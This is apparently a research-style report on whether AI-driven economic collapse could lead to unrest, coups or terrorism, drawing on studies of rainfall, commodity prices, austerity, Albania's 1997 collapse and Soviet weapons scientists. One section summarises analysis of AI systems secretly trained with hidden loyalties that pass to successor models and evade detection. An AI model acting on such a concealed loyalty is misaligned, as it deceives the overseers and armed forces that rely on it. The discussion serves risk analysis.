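| Evidence by late 2026 | Layoffs at some firms, with no measured rise in unemployment | Heavy borrowing and investment, with no general bust | Serious flaws and outages, with no financial crisis |

A government might have years to respond to a displacement spiral, but if it relied on taxing wages, it would lose revenue as AI replaced workers, even if company profits rose by as much as wages fell. An investment bust would shrink both profits and wages, and a cyber shock could leave a government with money it could not pay out.

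One kind of collapse could also set off another. A successful attack on a large AI company might frighten its investors into selling, and the fall in share prices could start an investment bust. A bust might protect some jobs by slowing the development of new AI, but a company short of cash might use the models it already has to cut staff faster.

A deliberate attack on a country's banks might itself be an act of war or terrorism. In that case, violence would have caused the economic collapse, so the case would not be evidence that collapse leads to violence. Job displacement and an investment bust can both begin without an attacker, so they are better tests of whether hardship comes before violence.

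## Whether economic collapse leads to unrest, civil war or repression

An economic collapse could cause violence inside a country in several ways. When work pays badly, a young man gives up less income by joining a militia. People who have lost jobs or savings may blame the government, a minority or whoever profited. A government that collects less tax also has less money for police and soldiers to keep order.

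These explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If low pay is the main cause of violence, violence should rise wherever wages fall, even if nobody is to blame. If grievance matters more, layoffs that companies chose to make should cause more violence than an equally deep slump caused by drought. If weak government is the main cause, a country that could still tax the owners of AI might get through mass unemployment with little fighting.

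### Rain, growth and civil war in Africa

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but war also makes countries poor, and bad government can cause both. To isolate the economy's effect on war, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall, which affects harvests but is not affected by war. They studied 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1981 to 1999. The typical country irrigated only 1% of its cropland, so economies tended to grow more slowly when rainfall was low.

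The study counted a country as being in conflict if fighting between its government and an organised group killed at least 25 people in a year. By this low threshold, the African countries it covered were in conflict 27% of the time. When economic growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of conflict in the following year rose by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of roughly half. The effect was about the same in richer, more democratic and more ethnically diverse countries.

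Miguel and colleagues think low pay and weak government together contribute to civil conflict. Many African states have never had the means to suppress rebels, and a slump gives militias more underemployed young men to recruit. The study's data fit both explanations but cannot distinguish between them.

The economist Antonio Ciccone objected that the earlier study used the change in rainfall from one year to the next. Rainfall tends to return to its average, so a "fall" may only mean that an ordinary year followed a very wet one. He found that higher rainfall went with more conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied, in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, that this result came from faulty code and outdated conflict data. The method doesn't work for industrialised countries, because a dry year there has no reliable effect on national income.

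### Coffee, oil and who gains from a boom

More income can also cause fighting if armed groups can seize it. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) compares coffee and oil, Colombia's two largest exports, during the country's civil war. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a fall in its price lowers rural wages. Producing oil takes few workers, but a rise in its price gives local governments more revenue for armed groups to steal.

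The final version of Dube and Vargas's study, published in 2013, covers more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. As a result, the average coffee-growing municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more war deaths, relative to places that grew no coffee. When oil prices rose by 137%, paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities rose by an extra 14%. They also checked satellite images and found that coffee farmers had not switched to coca, which would have been another reason for violence.

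They explain the pattern with a model in which people either work for a wage or live by robbing those who do. People turn to robbery until it pays no better than work, which happens when:

Lₛ ÷ S(Lₛ) = (r ÷ w) × K + L

Here L is the number of people, Lₛ is how many of them rob, and S is the share of output they steal. K is the amount of capital, r is what each unit of capital earns, and w is the wage. Each extra robber adds less to the total stolen than the one before, so the left side grows as Lₛ grows. The number of robbers therefore depends on r ÷ w, the earnings of capital relative to wages.

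A displacement spiral would raise that ratio. In an invented example, 100 people could each earn a wage of 1, capital earns 50, and robbers steal a share of all income equal to 2% times the square root of their number. Nine people then live by robbery. If AI cuts the wage to 0.8 and raises capital's earnings to 90, the number of robbers doubles to about 18, while total output rises about 10%. Violence could therefore rise even while AI is increasing GDP.

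However, the model leaves out the police and assumes that stealing from a capital-intensive industry is easy. Colombian paramilitaries drilled holes in pipelines and sold the oil. A gang could threaten the owner of a data centre, but it would struggle to steal computing power and sell it. Colombia also had large armed groups that fed and often paid their recruits, whereas unemployed professionals in a city like Frankfurt have no such groups to join.

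### Why the price studies disagree

In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that export price shocks in developing countries had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the shocks were large and the countries were already at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. In an earlier version of the paper (2011), they also found little sign that price shocks led to coups. They suspected that journals had published positive results more readily than null ones.

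Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Ciccone traces their null result to their price index, which gave each product a weight that changed with its share of the country's exports. If growing unrest drives coffee farmers off their land, coffee's weight falls, and the index moves even though no world price has changed. With fixed weights, a typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) lowered the chance of a new civil war by about 30%. Ciccone counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so the effect extends to large conflicts.

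A fall in farm prices of the same size would raise the risk of civil war by about 30%, so if a country had a 2% chance of civil war in a given year, its risk would still be small, at about 2.6%.

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined the results of 46 natural experiments. Price changes had no effect on conflict on average, but higher farm prices reduced it and higher oil prices increased it, as in Colombia. The oil result holds up well, but the farm price effect shrinks by more than half, and could be due to chance, once the calculation allows for real differences between the places studied.

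A single price change can also help some people and hurt others. McGuirk and Burke found in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* that higher food prices reduced fighting over territory in farming areas but increased violent theft of food, because people who had to buy food could afford less. Cheap AI would similarly help a shop owner who stops paying for bookkeeping but hurt the bookkeeper who loses the work.

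Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that losing paid work increases violence in poor farming countries, especially where a war is already under way. They give much less support to the idea that any large fall in GDP has this effect.

### Unemployment and insurgency

Governments that fight insurgents often pay for job programmes, on the theory that men with jobs will not plant bombs. In *Do Working Men Rebel?*, Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009) tested this theory in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Their data for Iraq alone included the place and date of nearly 150,000 attacks on coalition and government targets. They compared attacks with local unemployment, allowing for lasting differences between districts.

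In all three countries, higher unemployment was associated with fewer attacks on government forces. It had no significant relationship with insurgent attacks that killed civilians. The evidence from Afghanistan is weak by itself, but the three results together make it very unlikely that attacks rose with unemployment. This is surprising because violence destroys jobs, so one would expect the most violent districts to have the highest unemployment even if unemployment had no effect on violence.

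Berman and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot tell apart:

- Poor people sell information more cheaply. An army with a fixed budget for informants can buy more tips when incomes fall, and so catch more insurgents.
- Checkpoints and blast walls stop attackers, but they also stop goods and workers. Security measures would then cause both the unemployment and the calm.

The United States was paying for the war in Iraq, so local unemployment did not shrink the budget for informants or checkpoints. In an economic collapse, a bankrupt government would have little money for either. All three insurgencies had also begun before the study did, so it shows only how unemployment affects the amount of fighting in an existing war, not whether it helps start one.

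### Banking crises and budget cuts in rich democracies

Studies of rich countries mostly measure votes and protests, because civil wars there are rare. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far-right vote grew by about a third on average, which would take a party from 9% to 12%. The far left did not gain as much. The number of riots doubled, and anti-government demonstrations almost tripled. Most of these effects had faded ten years after the crisis.

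The journal version, *Going to extremes* (2016), found no such effect after ordinary recessions or after severe slumps without a financial crisis. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters forgive a slump caused by a war or an oil shock, but blame a banking crisis on greed and favouritism, especially if the government rescues the banks. If so, an AI investment bust that ended in bank rescues would be politically dangerous. A displacement spiral might be too, even without a banking crisis, because voters could blame the companies that had dismissed them.

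After financial crises, parliaments have also split into more parties and governing majorities have shrunk. A government might therefore find it hardest to pass an emergency law on AI or unemployment benefits when it needs one.

A government's response to a slump may affect unrest more than the slump itself. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when public spending was rising, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when it cut spending by 5% or more.

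They also estimated that in a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, raising spending cuts from 1% to 10% of GDP increases the expected number of incidents from 0.1 to 1 a year. If the cuts stay at 1% and the economy shrinks by 10% instead, the number rises only to 0.27. Tax rises had little effect. A government that lost its income from wage taxes could therefore probably avoid some unrest by taxing AI profits to keep its services running.

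Budget cuts and protests might both result from an underlying problem, so Ponticelli and Voth repeated their analysis using only the part of each cut that neighbouring countries' earlier policies would predict. They found a similar result, but this method is also imperfect because protests, like budget policies, can spread across borders.

Most of the incidents were strikes, riots and demonstrations, many of them peaceful. Spending cuts were much less strongly linked to assassinations and attempted coups. The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in democracies, perhaps because people elsewhere were too frightened to protest.

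### Threshing machines and robots

In one well-documented case, a machine that replaced workers caused riots. English farm labourers relied on threshing, beating grain out of the straw, to get them through the winter. Between the summers of 1830 and 1832 they rioted about 3,000 times. According to a description quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), they burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, sent landlords threatening letters from an imaginary "Captain Swing" and, above all, smashed threshing machines.

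In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) found more riots in places that had more threshing machines. Farmers who bought the machines might also have been harsh employers, which could itself have led to riots. To separate the two causes, they compared places by soil type, since farmers on heavy soil, which suits wheat, had more reason to buy a thresher however they treated their workers. This comparison also suggested that the machines were an important cause of the riots.

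Caprettini and Voth found that the machine led to less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where landowners had already enclosed the common land that poor families used. Voth drew a lesson about robots in an interview with the American Economic Association, arguing that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs.

An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas where people rioted. Violence against machines may therefore slow the job losses that provoke it. The riots never came close to bringing down the state, whose courts hanged 19 rioters and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

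Modern workers have mostly responded to automation by voting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* that people in 13 western European countries were more likely to vote for radical-right parties if robots threatened their jobs. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political machinery* that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in parts of the United States that had installed more robots. They calculated that without the robots installed in the preceding few years, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency. That estimate is fragile because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point.

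Severe hardship may make people less politically active. *The "losers of automation"* (Im, Mayer, Palier and Rovny, 2019) found that workers at risk of automation leaned towards the radical right mainly if they were just about coping financially. Those who were struggling tended not to vote. If AI had a similar effect, fear of losing a good job might radicalise voters more than losing it.

### Does poverty cause terrorism?

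Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, challenged the common belief that poverty leads to terrorism. They compared 129 dead Hezbollah fighters with the Lebanese population and found that 28% of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33% of the population, and 47% had at least a secondary education, compared with 38%. In a survey of Palestinians, unemployed people were no more likely than others to support attacks on Israelis. They concluded that terrorism is more like political activism, which also attracts educated people, than like property crime.

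Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *The Quality of Terror*, pointed out that researchers see only the people whom terrorist groups accept. If a slump doubles the number of volunteers, a group that needs ten attackers still takes ten, but can choose more capable ones. The attackers would look well educated even if poverty had driven most volunteers to apply.

*Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) found that when unemployment was high in the Palestinian territories, groups sent better-educated bombers against more important targets. But an earlier paper by the same economists, cited by Berman and colleagues, found fewer suicide attacks where unemployment was higher. A slump could therefore lead to fewer attacks, carried out by more capable people.

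Nobody has settled the dispute, partly because the two sides measure different things. Individual terrorists can be prosperous while poverty in their country still contributes to terrorism, for example if students take up arms on behalf of poorer people. Krueger and Malečková's evidence counts against the simplest story, in which someone loses a job to AI and becomes a terrorist.

### Displaced office workers in rich, ageing countries

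Most of the evidence on civil war concerns poor young men in the countryside. In a rich country, the people with the most to lose from AI would include accountants in their forties. The median age is about 19 in sub-Saharan Africa, 39 in the United States and 49 in Japan. Older people have homes and pensions to protect, and they commit far less violence at every income level. The countries in Blair and colleagues' studies were also, on average, only about 40% as rich as the world as a whole.

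Rich states can usually pay benefits and police every district, so tax revenue would have to fall a long way before an organised rebellion became practical. The United States did not have a civil war even in the Great Depression.

There is less reason to be confident about office workers, however, because they know how to organise, raise money and use computers, and research on terrorism suggests that education does not make people peaceful. Peter Turchin argues in *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when they produce more ambitious, educated people than they have good positions for. His critics doubt that anyone can measure this well enough to make predictions. If he is right, replacing lawyers and managers with AI could be more destabilising than replacing welders with robots.

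Germany is the most worrying precedent among industrialised countries. During the Great Depression, the Nazi Party grew from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, and Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. There was no civil war, but the Nazis took office legally and then abolished democracy. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke found in *Right wing political extremism in the Great Depression* (2012) that far-right parties gained most where the slump lasted, and where democracy was young or the country had lost the First World War. The Depression was therefore dangerous in combination with other weaknesses, and most of the older democracies survived it.

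*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists social unrest and political upheaval among the possible results of mass unemployment from AI. Evidence from rich countries supports that claim for protests, riots and votes for extremists, but offers very little support for it in the case of civil war, unless the collapse also destroyed the government's ability to raise money.

### Attacks on the AI industry

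People have already attacked AI companies and their property, though not always because of AI. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, crowds burned several driverless Waymo taxis. The cars were within reach, and some protesters distrusted their cameras.

In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Federal prosecutors said he carried a document about the danger that AI would cause human extinction. The same month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

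Losing a job to AI was not the stated motive in any of these cases. The cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that hostility to the AI industry can turn violent while unemployment is low. An economic collapse would give many more people a personal reason for that hostility.

Opinion polls are a poor guide to how many people would commit political violence. Westwood, Grimmer, Tyler and Nall (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, found that vague questions and inattentive respondents had greatly inflated earlier estimates of support. A survey that linked fear of AI to support for violence would need to specify the violent act and check that respondents were reading the questions.

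### The intelligence curse

Unrest can also push governments to share power. Ponticelli and Voth mention a well-known theory that western elites extended the vote to reduce the threat of revolution. Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 fits this theory, since Parliament passed it soon after the Swing riots. The theory assumes that ordinary people can cause unrest that rulers cannot easily suppress. Rulers also need those people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

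Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove these reasons to treat people well. They took the name from the "resource curse", the theory that governments with plenty of oil money neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. The argument goes like this:

1. Governments and companies pay for schools, health care and good wages partly because healthy, educated people produce more.
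2. AI becomes able to do most work better and more cheaply than people can.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from the companies that own AI, and companies get little of theirs from human work.
4. Spending on people no longer brings a return, so those in power gradually stop doing it. People who cannot strike or refuse to serve have little means of objecting.

Governments could gradually come to neglect people through successive budget decisions, even if no one intends to be cruel. For example, a city might close a training college because its graduates can't find work.

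Pensioners are a counterexample to Drago and Laine's argument. Most of them produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them because they vote and because younger people care about them. The same could be true of everyone if AI took over their work. The argument applies more strongly to governments that do not face elections, or that could stop holding them. Norway found its oil after it had built a strong democracy, and its example suggests that institutions can survive a windfall.

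Economists and political scientists also disagree about the resource curse. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over more than a century and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil began to protect dictators only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the profits from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger from AI depends on who collects the income. A ruler who owned the data centres would be in a much stronger position than one who had to tax several competing companies.

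### AI-enabled coups and repression

Rulers need people for repression as well as for production. A dictator's orders are worthless if soldiers refuse to fire, and coups often fail because too few officers join. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, examined in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) what could happen if AI took over these jobs. They identify three dangers:

- A head of state or military commander could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a small automated force might be enough.
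- Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly. If that model helped to build later ones, it could pass the hidden loyalty on, and armed forces might install the later models without knowing about it.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, and nobody on that staff would leak the plan.

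The analysis describes what could happen and does not measure how often it would. Armed forces adopt new systems slowly and usually buy from several suppliers, which would make it harder to spread AI with hidden loyalties. If rival companies are only months behind, other people will have similar AI to detect or resist a plot. Those who seized a capital would still need the people who run ports, hospitals and power stations to cooperate, at least until machines could do that work. These objections are weaker if AI progresses so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive.

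*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) provides measured evidence of a less dramatic form of repression, the use of facial recognition by police in China. After unrest in an area, local police bought more of the technology. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it had less of this effect where police had bought more. The technology therefore seems to have limited protest, though only by helping human police find people.

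In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) cite the view that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to overthrow. They also note that a state could win a race to build advanced AI and still be unstable at home. Officials could fight over who controlled the system, and surveillance would not prevent that.

An AI-enabled coup does not require an economic collapse. Fast progress in AI could cause both mass unemployment and a coup. Bazzi and Blattman found no clear link between export prices and coups, which gives some reason to doubt that a slump would add much to the risk of a coup. But their data come from a period when plotters had to win over human soldiers, many of whom cared about their pay.

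A collapse could help someone who was already planning to seize power. Frightened voters may accept emergency rule, and a divided parliament may be too weak to end it. A government that cannot pay 100,000 soldiers might also try to replace them with a few thousand drones. It would still need money for the drones, parts, electricity and technicians. A government that had lost its wage taxes but could still tax AI companies could do this more easily than one whose whole economy had failed.

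Successful repression would also make the usual statistics on unrest misleading. Riots and rebellions would become rarer, so a researcher who counted them would conclude that the country had become more stable, even though its people might be poor, closely watched and unable to change their government. If AI made that government permanent, the harm could outlast any civil war.

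## Terrorism with AI in a weakened state

A government that can no longer pay its soldiers and police may lose the guards at its armouries and laboratories. Terrorists could then obtain weapons, materials and expert help that used to be out of reach, and use AI to plan attacks with them. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the success rate times the severity, so the effects of AI and a collapse multiply if they remove different obstacles, but having both adds little if they remove the same one.

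The best evidence on collapse comes from the 1990s, before chatbots existed. Most of the evidence on AI comes from rich countries with working police forces, so any estimate of the combined effect has to draw on separate evidence about collapse and about AI.

### Attempt rate

A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which a bomb-making manual cannot, and a person who turns to it instead of a human mentor does not risk confiding in a police informant. Kempkey and colleagues think these advantages could encourage attacks by people who have no training and belong to no group. However, the conversations are only partly private, because AI companies watch for dangerous requests and keep records that police can obtain.

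Several attackers in 2025 used AI while planning, including the men who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, drove into a crowd in New Orleans and bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. AI doesn't seem to have helped them much. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, only the attackers died. The New Orleans attacker killed 14 people, but he used a pickup truck. A 2025 review by the analyst David Wells, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found no public case in which generative AI gave terrorists an ability they would have struggled to get elsewhere. Europol counted 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings in 2024, while terrorists used AI for propaganda and hate speech.

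These cases can't show whether AI increased the number of attempts. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will use them too, even if AI has never persuaded anyone to attack. Researchers would need to find that the total number of plots had risen, and then rule out other causes.

A collapse could lead to more attempted attacks by giving more people a motive, but the evidence that poverty motivates terrorists is weak. Terrorism is much more strongly associated with war. According to the Global Terrorism Index, about nine in ten attacks and 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. The political scientist James Piazza studied 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 and found that chronically failing states were more likely to host groups that attacked abroad.

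Part of this association is almost a matter of definition, since rebels fighting a civil war often bomb civilians as well. We can infer little from the figures about a country that suffers a depression but stays at peace.

A collapse could also bring many more bombings and shootings without bringing more attempts to kill thousands of people. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money usually avoid indiscriminate mass killing because it would turn those people against them. If the government disappears and an armed group starts running a district, the group has more supporters to lose.

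If a collapse made more people willing to attack and AI made more of them feel able to, the two effects on the number of attempts would multiply. For example, if 200 people are willing and 5% of them feel able, there are 10 attempts. If AI doubles that share, there are 20, and if a collapse also makes 10% more people willing, there are 22. The 10% figure assumes a weak link between hardship and terrorism, in which case most of the increase comes from AI.

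### Success rate: Albania's looted depots

An attack is more likely to succeed if the attackers have good weapons and the police are absent. Albania lost control of its weapons and much of its police force within about four months of a financial collapse.

About two-thirds of Albanians had put money into pyramid schemes, which paid early investors with the deposits of later ones. At their peak, the schemes' debts equaled almost half of the country's GDP. One scheme defaulted in November 1996, and riots began in January 1997 (Jarvis, 2000, *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes*). By March, the government had lost control of the south, many soldiers and police had deserted, and looters had taken a million weapons from the armouries. About 2,000 people died in the violence.

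Other counts of the looted weapons are lower. The demining organisation GICHD lists 549,775 weapons and 839 million items of ammunition. The Christian Science Monitor's *As Political Rebellion Boils in the South, Banditry Breaks Out* reported that a Kalashnikov cost $1 on the street. The ruling party also armed its own supporters, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1998* (1998). GICHD lists 24 accidental explosions at Albanian munitions sites between 1979 and 2021. Twenty of them happened in 1997 and killed at least 139 people.

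Some of the guns went over the border to the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), which was fighting Yugoslav forces. Khakee and Florquin interviewed 15 former KLA fighters for *Kosovo and the Gun*, and nine named Albania as the main source of weapons after 1997. One described groups of up to 300 people carrying rifles and rocket launchers over the mountains on their backs and on donkeys. Khakee and Florquin estimate that the KLA had about 20,000 fighters by 1999, with 1.6 to 2 weapons each, or 32,000 to 40,000 in all. Even if all of these had come from Albania's depots, arming the KLA would have taken only about 7% of the looted weapons, by the lower count.

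Collection programmes had recovered at most about 38% of the looted weapons by 2005. *Ready or Not?* (Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues, 2009) reports that they had gathered 201,365 weapons by then, but some of those may have been in private hands before 1997.

Albania is a better precedent for an AI investment bust than for a long depression. Its economy grew by 9% in 1996, and the disorder caused most of the 7% fall in output in 1997. People revolted because they had lost their savings in companies that senior officials had publicly supported. Albania was also poor and had left communism only six years earlier. A richer state could probably keep paying its soldiers through a similar shock.

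The case shows little about skills, since firing a rifle takes little training, and nothing about weapons that could kill thousands at once. The collapse of the Soviet Union put such weapons at risk.

### Success rate: unpaid Soviet weapons scientists

Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. The US National Academies repeatedly heard an estimate that mid-level researchers earned about $100 a month. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons centres, killed himself. His staff had gone unpaid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to a memo from the research network PONARS Eurasia.

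Western governments feared that these scientists would sell what they knew. In 1992 the United States, Russia and others agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. It has since spent more than $1.6 billion and made over 80,000 grants to scientists. The United States also helped secure or remove dangerous materials. In 1994 it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for at least 20 nuclear weapons.

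Ball and Gerber, in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, surveyed just over 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to find out whether the grants worked. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 25% among those without a Western grant and 12% among those with one. Russian grants made no such difference, according to the paper's abstract.

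The gap between 25% and 12% probably overstates what the grants achieved. Scientists who won them may have been better known abroad and had more to lose by taking a job in North Korea. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who worried Western governments most. The National Academies pointed out that grant holders usually stayed at institutes that still did weapons work, so some may have continued doing it.

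Even the 25% figure is a poor guide to how many scientists would help terrorists. A foreign government can offer a salary, a proper laboratory and legal protection, whereas working for a terrorist group would carry a high risk of prison. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon with the help of former Soviet scientists, though it is impossible to say how much the grants contributed to this.

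For nuclear weapons, materials matter even more than expertise, and AI cannot supply uranium. A 2024 National Academies study, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, concluded that nuclear terrorists would need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls, or the failure of the state itself. An economic collapse might make uranium available by causing either kind of failure.

### Success rate: Aum Shinrikyo goes shopping

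Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway, tried to exploit Russia's collapse. Its chief buyer, Kiyohide Hayakawa, spent 180 days there over 21 visits between 1992 and 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) separates what US investigators could confirm from what newspapers had alleged.

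The cult bought a Russian military transport helicopter and invited engineers to Japan to teach members how to maintain it. The investigators also confirmed that a member worked at the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre. Hayakawa's notes included the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices, but the investigators could not tell whether he had ever spoken to a seller. Russian officials denied reports that the Russian military had trained members, and the investigators could not confirm the reports.

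Aum had advantages that few terrorist groups have had. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Yet the biological programme seems to have harmed nobody, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves to what they had made.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* concludes that the cult probably never had a dangerous strain, and that even with one, it would have struggled with each later stage because its members lacked hands-on experience. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, thought chemical weapons were easier for terrorists because they depend less on such experience. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons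 Development Efforts* attributes the cult's failures partly to fantastical thinking and erratic leaders, so a more disciplined group might do better.

Ordinary policing delayed the cult more than anyone realised at the time. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not restart the biological programme until 1992. The police later missed a much better chance to intervene, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

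Aum's motive had little to do with hardship. According to Bleek, the cult seems to have turned to mass murder after it lost badly in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election. A collapse in one country can therefore help terrorists in another, including those who would have attacked anyway. It did not help Aum much, since the cult made its nerve agent in Japan.

### Success rate: AI and biological weapons

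AI might supply some of the knowledge that Aum lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

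The chatbots made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This does not prove that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the work, doing better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

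The participants' experience resembled Aum's in one respect. Chatbots often answered technical questions incorrectly, and novices could not always tell. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial is old by AI standards, and developers have become less confident about newer models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

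A threshold decision is a company's judgement about its own product, and it doesn't measure how many more novices would succeed with AI. The trial suggests that AI gave beginners modest help in 2025, but the companies' threshold decisions suggest that it may give them more now.

Hong and colleagues also gave all the trial's participants a fully equipped laboratory stocked with the right materials. Terrorists would have to find their own, but if a collapse left equipment and materials unguarded, their situation could be more like the participants', and any help from AI would be more useful to them.

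### Success rate: drones

Armed groups have used drones much more than biological weapons. Examples include the Mexican cartels and the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had been making drones since 2019. Ukraine reportedly sent the Syrian group about 150 more drones and some 20 experienced operators before the group helped overthrow the government in December 2024. According to the same reports, Ukraine's help played only a modest role.

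Most of these drones needed a skilled pilot, but AI could change that. By 2025 some Ukrainian units had software that let one person choose a target while several drones coordinated the strike among themselves. Kempkey and colleagues found no case of swarms choosing and attacking targets in combat with no human involved.

If armed groups obtained this software, a collapse could make it more useful to them by supplying the drones. Soldiers who desert a modern army might sell its drones, as Albanians sold rifles. Unlike a Kalashnikov, which still works after decades in a barn, a drone needs batteries and spare parts, and its software may become useless once the other side learns to jam the drone. Looted drones would probably be most dangerous in the first year or two.

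It is harder to lose track of experienced people than of drones, but experienced people can do more damage. Research by Thomas Hegghammer suggests that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home to take part in a plot. The plots they joined were more likely to kill someone than plots without them.

### What could leak in a future collapse

A collapse in a country with a large AI industry could release things that Albania and the Soviet Union did not have, most obviously the files of AI models that companies have not made public. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should keep these files from terrorists much as they restrict the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. A bankrupt developer might dismiss its security team, and an angry or unpaid engineer might copy the files before leaving.

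The theft of an AI model can be harder to detect than the theft of a rifle. A thief can copy the model's files and leave the originals in place, so the company might never notice. Nobody could collect all the stolen copies afterwards, as a weapons collection programme would try to do with rifles, because anyone with a copy can make more.

Two things limit the danger. The files would be among a bankrupt company's most valuable assets, so its creditors would want to protect them. The theft also helps terrorists only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. If public models are six months behind, the terrorists gain a six-month head start, and they still need expensive chips to run the model. The theft matters far more if the gap is several years.

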